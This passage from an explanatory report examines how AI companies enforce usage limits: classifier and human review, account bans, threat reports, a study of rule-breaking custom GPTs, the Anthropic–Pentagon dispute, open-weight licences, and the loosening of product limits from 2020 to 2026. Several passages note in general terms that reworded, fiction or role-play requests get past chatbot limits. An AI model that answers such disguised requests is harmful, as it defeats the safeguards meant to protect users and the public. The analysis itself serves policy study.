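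Autopilot and Super Cruise are more alike, because both need a driver, but the available crash counts don't give a fair comparison. Tesla's cars can report some crashes automatically, while most of its competitors rely on customers to report them. Tesla's reports are also incomplete, because they mostly cover crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and an airbag deploys in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The systems also have different owners and run on different roads. Super Cruise could have fewer crashes per mile simply because limited-access highways have no junctions.

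Some crashes in cars with Autopilot have little to do with the system's limits. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in a recent Texas case overrode Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator before the car hit a house.

There is much better evidence on whether a limit was enforced than on how many lives enforcement saved. Tesla's written limit did not keep Autopilot off the roads where Brown and McGee used it. A working block would have, if Tesla had drawn the boundary correctly.

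### Why a road limit is easier to enforce

A car can measure whether it is within a road limit by determining its own position and comparing it with a map that engineers prepared beforehand. This check doesn't rely on the driver, who can't change the result by describing the road differently. Someone could fake a GPS signal, but that takes equipment and effort, whereas anyone can easily reword a request to a chatbot.

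The car can also keep Autosteer from starting before anything goes wrong. The driver then steers as usual and loses only some convenience. Leaving the domain during a trip is more difficult because the system has to return control to someone who may not be ready. Weather is also harder to measure than position, and light rain can turn into a storm while the car is still on a permitted road.

Tesla's attempts to keep drivers attentive more closely resemble limits on language tasks. A car can't measure attention directly, so for years Tesla's cars inferred it from small forces on the steering wheel. Drivers learned to fool the check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. Even an honest driver could hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for attention, much as a disguised request can meet a chatbot's requirements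 for a permitted topic.

A chatbot usually has to infer what a request is for from the user's words alone, and those words are chosen by the person the limit is supposed to restrain. This is why a model can refuse nearly all plain off-list requests and still answer most disguised ones. Better models and filters make the inference more accurate, but they still can't measure a request's purpose directly.

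Some parts of a language task do have measurable edges, however, and a permission layer can enforce those:

| Intended limit | What software can measure | What it still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss only a customer's own orders | Which account is logged in and which orders belong to it | Whether the conversation is still about orders |
| Summarise only published articles | Whether a file came from the public archive | Whether the summary is accurate |
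| Pay only small, deserved refunds | The amount and the date of the order | Whether the customer's complaint is true |
| Help only with school chemistry | Whether the account belongs to a school | What the student wants the answer for |

The newsletter tool is most like Super Cruise, as long as users can't paste in their own text. The chemistry tutor is least like it, because the one thing software can measure is a poor indicator of the danger.

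Someone writing a permitted-task list can therefore make it easier to enforce by replacing topics with records, accounts, amounts and fixed choices wherever possible. This makes the system less flexible, because it can't help a customer whose problem matches none of the fixed choices, just as Waymo can't take a passenger one street beyond its service area.

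## Enforcing usage policies on customers

The company that supplies the model behind the shop's assistant sells the same model to businesses with very different needs, so it can't limit them to fixed choices. Instead, it writes a usage policy, usually a list of prohibited uses, and tries to catch customers who break it. A contract that listed permitted tasks would need the same kind of enforcement.

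### From terms of use to reports to the authorities

Terms of use give the developer the right to close an account or sue. They do little against someone who signs up under a false name. They also reach many people only indirectly, since the shop agrees to them but its customers may never read them. If one shopper misuses the assistant, the developer may see only traffic from the shop's API key, a password-like code that lets the shop's software use the model. Closing the shop's account would cut off every other shopper too.

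Automatic classifiers can check far more messages than any staff could read. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) describes two methods for finding images of child sexual abuse that users upload to its own products. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, so it makes few mistakes but misses new images. Classifiers can catch new images but make more errors. Most other misuse has no fingerprint to match, and a dual-use request can look the same whether its sender is honest or not.

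Human reviewers can read a whole conversation, compare accounts and look things up elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake expert community, with plagiarised academic work and an index that favoured Russia. A classifier that checked only the posts would not have found the rest.

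But reviewers are slow, and even a good classifier gives them a lot to read. Suppose 100 of a million conversations break the rules, and the classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Reviewers must then read about 1,090 conversations to find 90 violations, or about twelve per violation. Complicated cases, such as the espionage campaign of 2025, can take days.

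Once reviewers confirm a violation, the company can warn the user, suspend the account or ban it. A warning makes sense for someone who didn't know the rule, but it also lets a deliberate offender know to be more careful. A ban closes an account but doesn't stop the person from opening another. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that, after finding a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, OpenAI therefore banned the existing accounts and also blocked new registrations.

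Some offenders use an honest customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The company that had agreed to the terms of use, passed the registration checks and supplied the payment details had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It can ban people for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as for misuse, so the total is a poor measure of how many were dangerous. Users filed about 52,000 appeals, and about 1,700 succeeded.

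Those figures leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, there were 1,700, or about 0.1% of all bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 47,000. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because someone running a thousand spam accounts has little reason to appeal. But plenty of honest users may have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing.

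The last step is to report a case to the authorities, who can identify and arrest people. In the same six months, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Reporting is less useful against a foreign government's operatives, because police in the company's country usually can't arrest them.

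### Testing the chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI lets customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, by adding instructions, files and connections to other services. Customers can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store after a review that combines automatic and human checks. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how well published GPTs follow OpenAI's rules.

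They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", which relate to rules against romantic companions, breaches of privacy and academic cheating. They found 821 custom GPTs and could test 782 of them. GPT-4o wrote five plain requests for each one, based on its description, and then judged whether the replies broke a more detailed version of the relevant rule. A custom GPT failed if even one of its replies was judged to break the rule.

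By this standard, 459 of them, or 58.7%, broke the rules. The rate was 98.0% for the romantic group, about two-thirds for the academic group and 7.4% for the cybersecurity group.

GPT-4o's judgements matched a person's on 39 of 40 exchanges, which is reassuring for plain requests. The team also tried requests disguised as fiction or role-play, but left them out of the main test because three human judges agreed with one another on them barely more often than chance. If trained people can't agree on whether a reply breaks a written rule, neither a classifier nor a review team can enforce that rule consistently.

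The 58.7% isn't an estimate for the whole store, because the search words were chosen to find products likely to break the rules. A search for "girlfriend" will mostly return products whose makers meant to break the rule. It is still surprising that so many had passed a review, since some were recognizable as violations from their names alone.

To see whether the customers or OpenAI's own models were responsible for the violations, Rodriguez and colleagues put the same requests to the ordinary versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They could repeat 688 of the 782 tests. GPT-4's result matched the custom GPT's in 93% of them, and GPT-4 failed 348 (91%) of the 382 tests that the custom GPTs had failed. Most of the violations therefore did not depend on anything the customer had added. For example, one popular custom GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete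 university essay when asked, as the ordinary model would have.

This puts too much blame on the model in the romantic group. OpenAI's rule forbids custom GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". The rule concerns a product's purpose, so an ordinary chatbot doesn't break it by going along with one flirtatious request, but a product called a virtual girlfriend does. The customers in this group also made their own additions, including romantic characters and links to outside services selling similar chatbots.

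The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company asked them to report each custom GPT separately through a public form, which wasn't practical for hundreds of GPTs. Two weeks after that, seven of the GPTs had disappeared from the store.

Cost doesn't explain such a weak response. The whole evaluation cost $10.06, or just over a cent per chatbot, while five minutes of a human reviewer's time would cost about $1.25. The models in the study are now old, and OpenAI may check its store more carefully today. But unlike companies' own enforcement figures, the study reports both how many products the researchers examined and how many broke the rules.

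### What the threat reports count

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the most serious misuse they stop. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American debates about AI and technology. OpenAI described the Russian campaign with the fake expert community in August, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation in October. The campaign with by far the most accounts tried to copy the model behind ChatGPT by collecting its answers. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to it, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

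Anthropic's September report covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fake dating apps to a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* adds that five of the cases involved biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. Anthropic describes all of these as its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

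A separate study, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is closer to a systematic count. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. In about two-thirds of these cases, users had used AI to prepare an attack, for instance by writing malware. In 6.5%, they had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into.

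All of these figures count what the companies caught. To judge how well enforcement works, one would need the share of misuse caught:

Share caught = misuse caught / (misuse caught + misuse missed)

Nobody outside the companies knows how many serious attackers use their models, and the companies may not know either. The 832 accounts could be most of the serious attackers using Claude or a small fraction of them.

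Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of the 832 accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic thinks attackers became more dangerous, but the share could also have risen because its investigators got better at finding skilled attackers or kept more detailed records on them.

A company can estimate how many abusive accounts it misses by adapting a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one detection method finds 200 abusive accounts, a second finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second method found 15% of the accounts on the first list. If it finds 15% of all abusive accounts, there are about 1,000, of which the two methods together have caught 320. The true number is probably higher, because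 both methods tend to catch careless offenders and miss careful ones. A company could also have its own staff pose as offenders and record how many it catches.

A company may also see only a small part of a case it does catch. In the Russian operation from October, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and OpenAI usually didn't see them use it to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026). Almost any list of permitted tasks for an office assistant would include writing progress reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may also use different AI models for different parts of their work, so each company may see only some of it.

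### When the Pentagon rejected two limits

Closing an account is a serious threat to a scammer, but some customers are powerful enough to punish the supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with one such customer, the US Department of War (the Pentagon).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the timeline from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

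Amodei argued in a public statement that AI models were not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He also thought the law had fallen behind on surveillance. The government can legally buy records of where people go and what they read online, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A contract that allowed any lawful use would let the government use AI this way.

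The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in doing either thing, but that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. It also had a practical concern, which Eastman (2026) sums up in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* as not wanting to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Commanders might not know in advance whether Claude would treat an urgent request as prohibited, and they would have little time to wait for the company's lawyers to decide.

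Each side had a reasonable point about who should set limits on military AI. The Pentagon, unlike Anthropic, answers to elected politicians. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" doesn't protect people where the law has a gap, and those people weren't party to the contract.

The government then went much further than cancelling a contract. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

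Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government rather than a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order permanently blocked the measures challenged in that case but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

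The second case concerned a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that the use of Claude in its systems, by its own staff or by contractors, was a national security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also complained that it had no proper notice or chance to respond. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November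 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but it couldn't make them apply to the Pentagon's use of AI in general. Even Judge Lin's ruling, the more favorable of the two rulings for the company, lets the Pentagon buy from a supplier with looser terms. A contract limit on a powerful customer protects the public only if the other suppliers insist on it too, or if a law imposes it on everyone. If the appeals ruling stands, suppliers will have more reason to avoid such limits, since refusing to drop them could lose them business well beyond the contract in dispute.

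The dispute was over only two prohibited uses. A list of permitted tasks would have excluded far more of what the customer wanted to do, and would probably have been harder to defend.

### Licences on models that anyone can download

Anthropic can at least stop supplying a customer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has only a licence to rely on and may never learn that anyone has broken the terms.

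Meta's acceptable use policy for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the Chinese military's leading research academy, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use and described the result, ChatBIT, in a published paper. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it couldn't revoke access to a model the researchers had already downloaded, and suing a foreign army was not realistic.

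Within days Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended this to several allied governments. Until then, the ban had mainly restrained organisations that care about breaking a licence. An American defence contractor's lawyers would have told it not to use Llama, while the Chinese researchers used it without permission. The exception removed that imbalance, but it also showed that a written limit is easy for the developer to waive, as well as for users to ignore.

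Licences have some effect on businesses, which can be sued and often have to show customers that they follow the rules. The largest open-weight models also need expensive servers, so many people use them through a hosting company that can set and enforce its own policy. Neither licences nor hosting policies constrain a government or a well-funded criminal group with its own servers.

The better the freely available models are, the more this weakens enforcement on closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

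These are averages over particular tests, and the gap can be smaller on some tasks. But they suggest banning a skilled attacker from a closed model denies them its level of hacking ability for roughly half a year. That is long enough for software companies to fix many flaws, if they have access to a strong model themselves. A ban does nothing to prevent harms that older models can already cause, such as by writing romance scams.

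### What partial enforcement achieves

The best defence of usage policies is that they can be useful without catching every violator. Similarly, locks and cameras reduce theft even though shops don't catch every shoplifter.

Enforcement makes misuse more expensive and less convenient. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators in the October case had to hide their location with VPNs, which route internet traffic through another country. The people copying ChatGPT's model needed thousands of accounts. A banned criminal can also lose the tools they had built around an account, at least until they open another. These obstacles are small for a government, but they probably deter many casual offenders, who make up most of the people a policy has to restrain.

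The case is stronger for the other benefit, which is evidence. Because the Russian operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT, OpenAI could read what they were telling their superiors and share it with the authorities. If they had used an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody outside the group would have seen those reports. Anthropic has used its study of the 832 accounts to design safeguards that detect and block activities such as writing malware and stealing data in bulk.

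Stricter enforcement could therefore drive some serious offenders to models where nobody can watch them, so a fall in detected cases may be bad news. This isn't a reason for companies to tolerate misuse in order to observe it.

When a company finds few cases of misuse, that is only limited evidence that its safeguards work. Anthropic's September report found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model. Their stronger safeguards may explain this. But both models were new, and Mythos was available only to approved organisations, so there would have been fewer cases even with ordinary safeguards.

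Usage policies are much easier to enforce when the product has a narrow purpose. A request to debug 500 lines of code is normal on a general chatbot, and a reviewer has to guess what the code is for. The same request is off the list for the clothing shop's assistant, whoever sends it. The shop can end that conversation without working out the user's intentions, and a mistake does the user little harm because they can get coding help elsewhere.

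## How product limits loosened, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting other firms build applications on GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI reviewed what each application was for and had to approve it before launch, rather than relying on catching misuse afterwards. This review, which OpenAI dropped after a little over two years, is the closest precedent for a permitted-task list on a general-purpose model.

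### The review of GPT-3 applications

Reviewers asked whether OpenAI already supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse (OpenAI, 2020). The company was especially wary of applications that could write large amounts of text on any subject, because they are easy to misuse. Developers could reduce the risk by restricting topics, limiting text length, or having a person check the text.

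OpenAI also published guidelines that sorted uses into categories, from those it almost always approved to those it disallowed. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, Tingiris (2021) warned them that they could be sure whether a use was allowed only after the review. Tingiris built an example app that answered questions only from a file of prepared answers, and judged that it belonged in the category OpenAI almost always approved.

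The table also lists some less favoured uses, most of them from three threads on OpenAI's developer forum where developers and staff quoted the guidelines: *Confused with the use case guideline*, *Safety guidance* and *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*

| What the application did | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Answered questions from a prepared file | Almost always approved |
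| Summarised up to a paragraph, with a filter for unsafe content | Sometimes approved |
| Chatted socially on a few fixed topics, with very strong controls | Occasionally approved |
| Chatted about anything | Disallowed, or subject to a very high bar |
| Flirted with the user | Disallowed |
| Generated tweets or Instagram posts | Disallowed |
| Misled users into thinking a person was answering | Disallowed |

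The entry for open-ended chatbots is vague because a member of OpenAI's staff called them a disallowed use, while the company's guidelines could allow a friendship bot that met a very high standard. OpenAI worried that people would become attached to such a chatbot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice.

Even a list this detailed had loopholes. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer noticed that someone could upload a long document to a question-answering app and ask for a summary. OpenAI favoured question answering but approved summarization only sometimes, and only a paragraph at a time.

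OpenAI enforced its position on chatbots. Jason Rohrer, a game developer, had created a friendly chatbot called Samantha and let other people customise it. One man made a version that imitated his dead fiancée. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that OpenAI asked for changes, including automated monitoring, and cut off access to GPT-3 when Rohrer refused. Rohrer, who thought the idea that such chatbots could be dangerous was "laughable", ran Samantha on weaker models for a while before shutting it down.

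### From approval to monitoring

The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) gives the dates on which the company dismantled this system:

- **15 November 2021:** OpenAI renamed its "Use case guidelines" as "Usage guidelines" and added a section on content.
- **25 October 2022:** Developers still had to submit their applications, but those who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval.
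- **9 November 2022:** Developers no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI said it would look for violations with automatic and manual monitoring instead.
- **15 February 2023:** OpenAI combined its rules on uses and content into a single policy.

The 2021 name change reflected a shift from guidelines that sorted applications by purpose to a section on the content that a model could produce. Three days later, OpenAI (2021) removed the waitlist for GPT-3 and published a list of forbidden content that included harassment, spam and malware. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), developers could put its models into almost any product that avoided a list of disallowed uses, whereas in 2020 OpenAI had to approve each application first.

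OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after it stopped requiring registration. The review rules had applied to outside developers, so ChatGPT didn't break them. But it was an open-ended chatbot, and about a year earlier OpenAI had told developers not to build those.

### Google's chatbot about dogs

Google had a comparable model, LaMDA, and at first limited it to a few activities. In August 2022 Google began giving the public access through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered three activities. Users could name a place and explore it in their imagination, have LaMDA break a goal into smaller tasks, or talk about dogs (Google, 2022). The conversation about dogs was supposed to stay on topic even if the user tried to change the subject.

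After a year of internal testing, Google still found that LaMDA sometimes produced stereotypes about gender or culture and had trouble telling harmless requests from hostile ones. The company said its filters and other protections had minimised the risk but not eliminated it.

In February 2023, about six months after the app opened, Google announced Bard, a general chatbot that also used LaMDA but without the app's restriction to a few activities. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, suggested using Bard to explain discoveries from a space telescope to a nine-year-old or to learn about football strikers. Google chose a smaller version of LaMDA because it needed less computing power and could serve more people. The company gave Bard to trusted testers first and promised a high standard of safety.

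### How the rules on health advice changed

OpenAI's rules on health loosened over several years. Each policy in this table narrowed what the previous one had prohibited.

| Policy | What it prohibited |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Telling people that they have or don't have a health condition, or how to treat one |
| October 2025 | Giving tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement |
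| November 2026 | Building or offering tools that give other people such advice without that involvement |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) left it unclear whether a person could ask ChatGPT for tailored advice about their own blood test. The 2026 wording removes most of that doubt because its restriction applies to people who build tools for others. It also forbids anyone from suggesting that the AI has professional credentials.

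In January 2026, ten weeks after the October policy took effect, OpenAI launched a health service. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records, get help understanding test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI said the service was not for diagnosis or treatment. Health information stayed in that space, and ChatGPT could not use it in ordinary conversations.

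OpenAI abandoned the separation later that year, when it made the service widely available in the United States. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, over 70% of early users were still discussing health in the main chat. ChatGPT can now use people's records in any conversation if they give permission.

This was a reasonable response to how people behaved, since a protected space does little for someone who asks their questions elsewhere. But OpenAI could instead have made ChatGPT better at moving health questions into the protected space. It had already planned for ChatGPT to suggest that space when a health question came up.

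The permission soon became easier to give. At the general release, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records to personalise an answer. Since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which allows "low-risk actions" by default. ChatGPT still cannot edit a hospital's records, and OpenAI still does not train its models on connected health data.

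Better models make some of this loosening easier to defend. Ashley Alexander, who runs OpenAI's health products, told reporters the company's latest models recommend emergency care in more than 99% of cases that need it. OpenAI also said over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a thousand of them had an emergency, a 1% failure rate would mean 3,000 missed emergencies a week. The real number could be much higher or lower, because people describe their symptoms less clearly than a test does and may seek help anyway. Still, health advice as a whole can't count as a low-stakes task, because a single wrong answer could contribute to a death.

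### From giving answers to making purchases

OpenAI's limits on its agents have loosened in a similar way. In January 2025 the company released Operator, which could use websites on a person's behalf, to subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing Operator*, that it had trained the agent to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant. Operator could fill a basket with groceries, but it was supposed to ask for approval before placing the order.

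In July 2025 OpenAI updated its rules to cover a new product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to automate stock trading or other investments. It also barred them from using the agent to make decisions about matters such as credit, housing or employment without human involvement.

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being prompted, using accounts the user connects. Operator could already place an order with the user's approval, so the main changes are that Dots can act unprompted and that far more people can afford them.

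Some mistaken purchases do much more harm than others. A customer can usually return an unwanted coat, but perhaps not a plane ticket. An agent that buys things can therefore stay fairly low-stakes if it has a spending cap and can buy only from sellers that accept returns.

OpenAI broadened its written rules as its agents did more. The October 2025 policy required human review of high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas. The November 2026 policy requires it for high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. A user who has an agent submit a claim for public benefits would probably need to check the claim first, even though the agent doesn't decide whether to grant it.

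### Why the limits loosened

People want help with far more than a short list of tasks could cover. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified a large sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Each of those categories covers thousands of tasks. However, because such studies look at a chatbot that allows almost anything, they can't show whether people would have rejected a narrower one.

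The growth in health questions is more direct evidence, because OpenAI changed its product in response. The number of people asking them each week rose from 230 million in January 2026 to over 300 million by the general release. OpenAI said it ended the separate space because users found it hard to keep their health apart from the rest of their lives.

Meta's experience also suggests that limits can make a chatbot unpopular. Three months before ChatGPT came out, Meta released BlenderBot, which it designed to change the subject if a user asked about religion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". That can't be the whole explanation, because BlenderBot also made racist comments, so it was not especially safe, and ChatGPT benefited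 from extensive training on people's feedback.

The evidence that competition loosened product limits is strongest for Google. After ChatGPT appeared, the company declared a "code red," proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Fortune (2023) described Bard's launch as a response to mounting competition. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products.

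Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics work until the company fired her, thought Google had been slow to release its AI mainly because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Some of Google's concerns were commercial. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer caused harm. If Gebru is right, the restrictions on LaMDA were likely to last only as long as caution was good for business.

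Competition is a weaker explanation for the end of the GPT-3 review, because OpenAI relaxed the review before ChatGPT set off the race. Developers had some alternatives by then, as Samantha's move to other models shows, but those models were less convincing.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). If 20,000 of those developers had each submitted one application, and each application had taken two hours to review, the reviews would have taken 40,000 hours. That would have occupied more than 20 people for a year, not counting repeat reviews of applications that changed.

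The review process and rule changes also burdened developers. According to Tingiris, the review form asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and answers about the application and its growth plans. In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer complained that OpenAI had changed its rules while their team was building an application, which was then no longer allowed.

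There is no direct proof that these costs ended the review. But seven months before OpenAI stopped making developers wait, it said in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it was trying to minimise "excessive friction" in its safety requirements.

OpenAI said progress on safeguards allowed it to remove the waitlist in 2021. It had trained models to follow instructions more closely and offered developers a free filter for harmful content. It later said it had also become more confident that it could detect misuse. These reasons are plausible, because a company that can spot misuse quickly has less need to prevent it in advance.

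Outsiders had little way to check how good the safeguards were. In March 2022 OpenAI was still considering whether it could share statistics on safety incidents. When it announced the removal of the waitlist, the company acknowledged that it banned adult content because its systems couldn't reliably tell harmful from acceptable material.

The writer Gwern Branwen predicted the move from answering questions to taking actions in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a system limited to giving information would lose out to one that could act, because an agent saves the time and money people would otherwise spend approving and carrying out each step. He also argued that an agent can learn and reason better because it can choose which data to examine, what to try next and when to use outside tools.

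The progression from ChatGPT to Operator to Dots fits this prediction well. It is less clear how much of that progression Gwern's reasons explain, since OpenAI's competitors were building agents too. The argument also doesn't apply to Bard or to the early loosening of limits on health advice, because those systems only produced text. Even if agents usually outperform tools, a company can still limit an agent to a short list of actions.

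### Limits that tightened

Companies have also imposed new limits. In October 2025, Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Families, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with one of its chatbots, had sued the company. It planned to offer minors set activities instead, such as making videos and stories with characters. Google had moved in the opposite direction with LaMDA, from set activities to open conversation.

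In 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotic conversations for adults who verified their age, but it later dropped the plan, according to InsideHook's *OpenAI Won’t Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot* (2026). There was clearly some demand for such conversations. In Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, the head of the chatbot platform Pandorabots estimates that about 30% of chatbot interactions become romantic or sexual.

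That figure is probably far too high for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. But even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large market, so OpenAI's decision shows that companies don't always loosen limits when there is demand for it.

Political campaigning has stayed off limits since at least 2021, though the boundary is now more precise. OpenAI lets people use its models to draft a speech for someone to deliver, but not to produce campaign messages at scale or run a public campaign chatbot. Listing a task together with its setting allows a harmless use without permitting every campaign use.

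Advance approval has also returned for a few customers. OpenAI already required it for national security and intelligence work, and the November 2026 policy adds law enforcement and companies that resell direct access to its models. Reviewing these customers is practical because they are far fewer than the GPT-3 developers were.

A small developer can go further and withdraw a product. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* reports that Luke Whiting and a friend closed their entertainment chatbot after finding that many of its users were in distress, including some who were close to homelessness or thinking about self-harm. The founders had much less to lose by closing it than a company with investors and millions of customers would.

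### Was loosening a failure or a response to evidence?

OpenAI had good evidence for relaxing at least one of its limits. It had expected people to use GPT-3 to write long, misleading articles, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading material might be more dangerous. Keeping the caps would have inconvenienced honest users for little benefit.

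The review as a whole also protected less than it seemed to. By March 2022, while the review was still in force, OpenAI had caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. Some were promoting dubious medical products and others were role-playing racist fantasies. Neither use had featured prominently in OpenAI's early plans. It is unclear how many of these people used approved applications, because developers could experiment with the model before launching anything. The review may therefore have worked better on finished products than these cases suggest.

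OpenAI published no comparable evidence for allowing open-ended chatbots. Its old worries about attachment, misuse and medical advice were good predictions of what people would do. Hundreds of millions of people now ask ChatGPT about their health, and a Florida man is suing OpenAI over what he calls "extremely dangerous medical recommendations". He says they delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. The court has not yet ruled.

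Accurate predictions don't prove that the ban should have stayed. Alexander argues that people already search the internet for medical information and that many can't see a doctor promptly. ChatGPT may well help more of them than it harms. To find out, researchers would have to compare the health of similar people with and without access, because the number of users shows only that people find it useful.

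The loosening was partly a response to evidence and partly a decision to accept more risk, and the two are often hard to tell apart afterwards. OpenAI said in 2020 that it would support more uses as it gained experience, but it didn't say what results would justify each change. Its change log usually records what changed and when, with little explanation.

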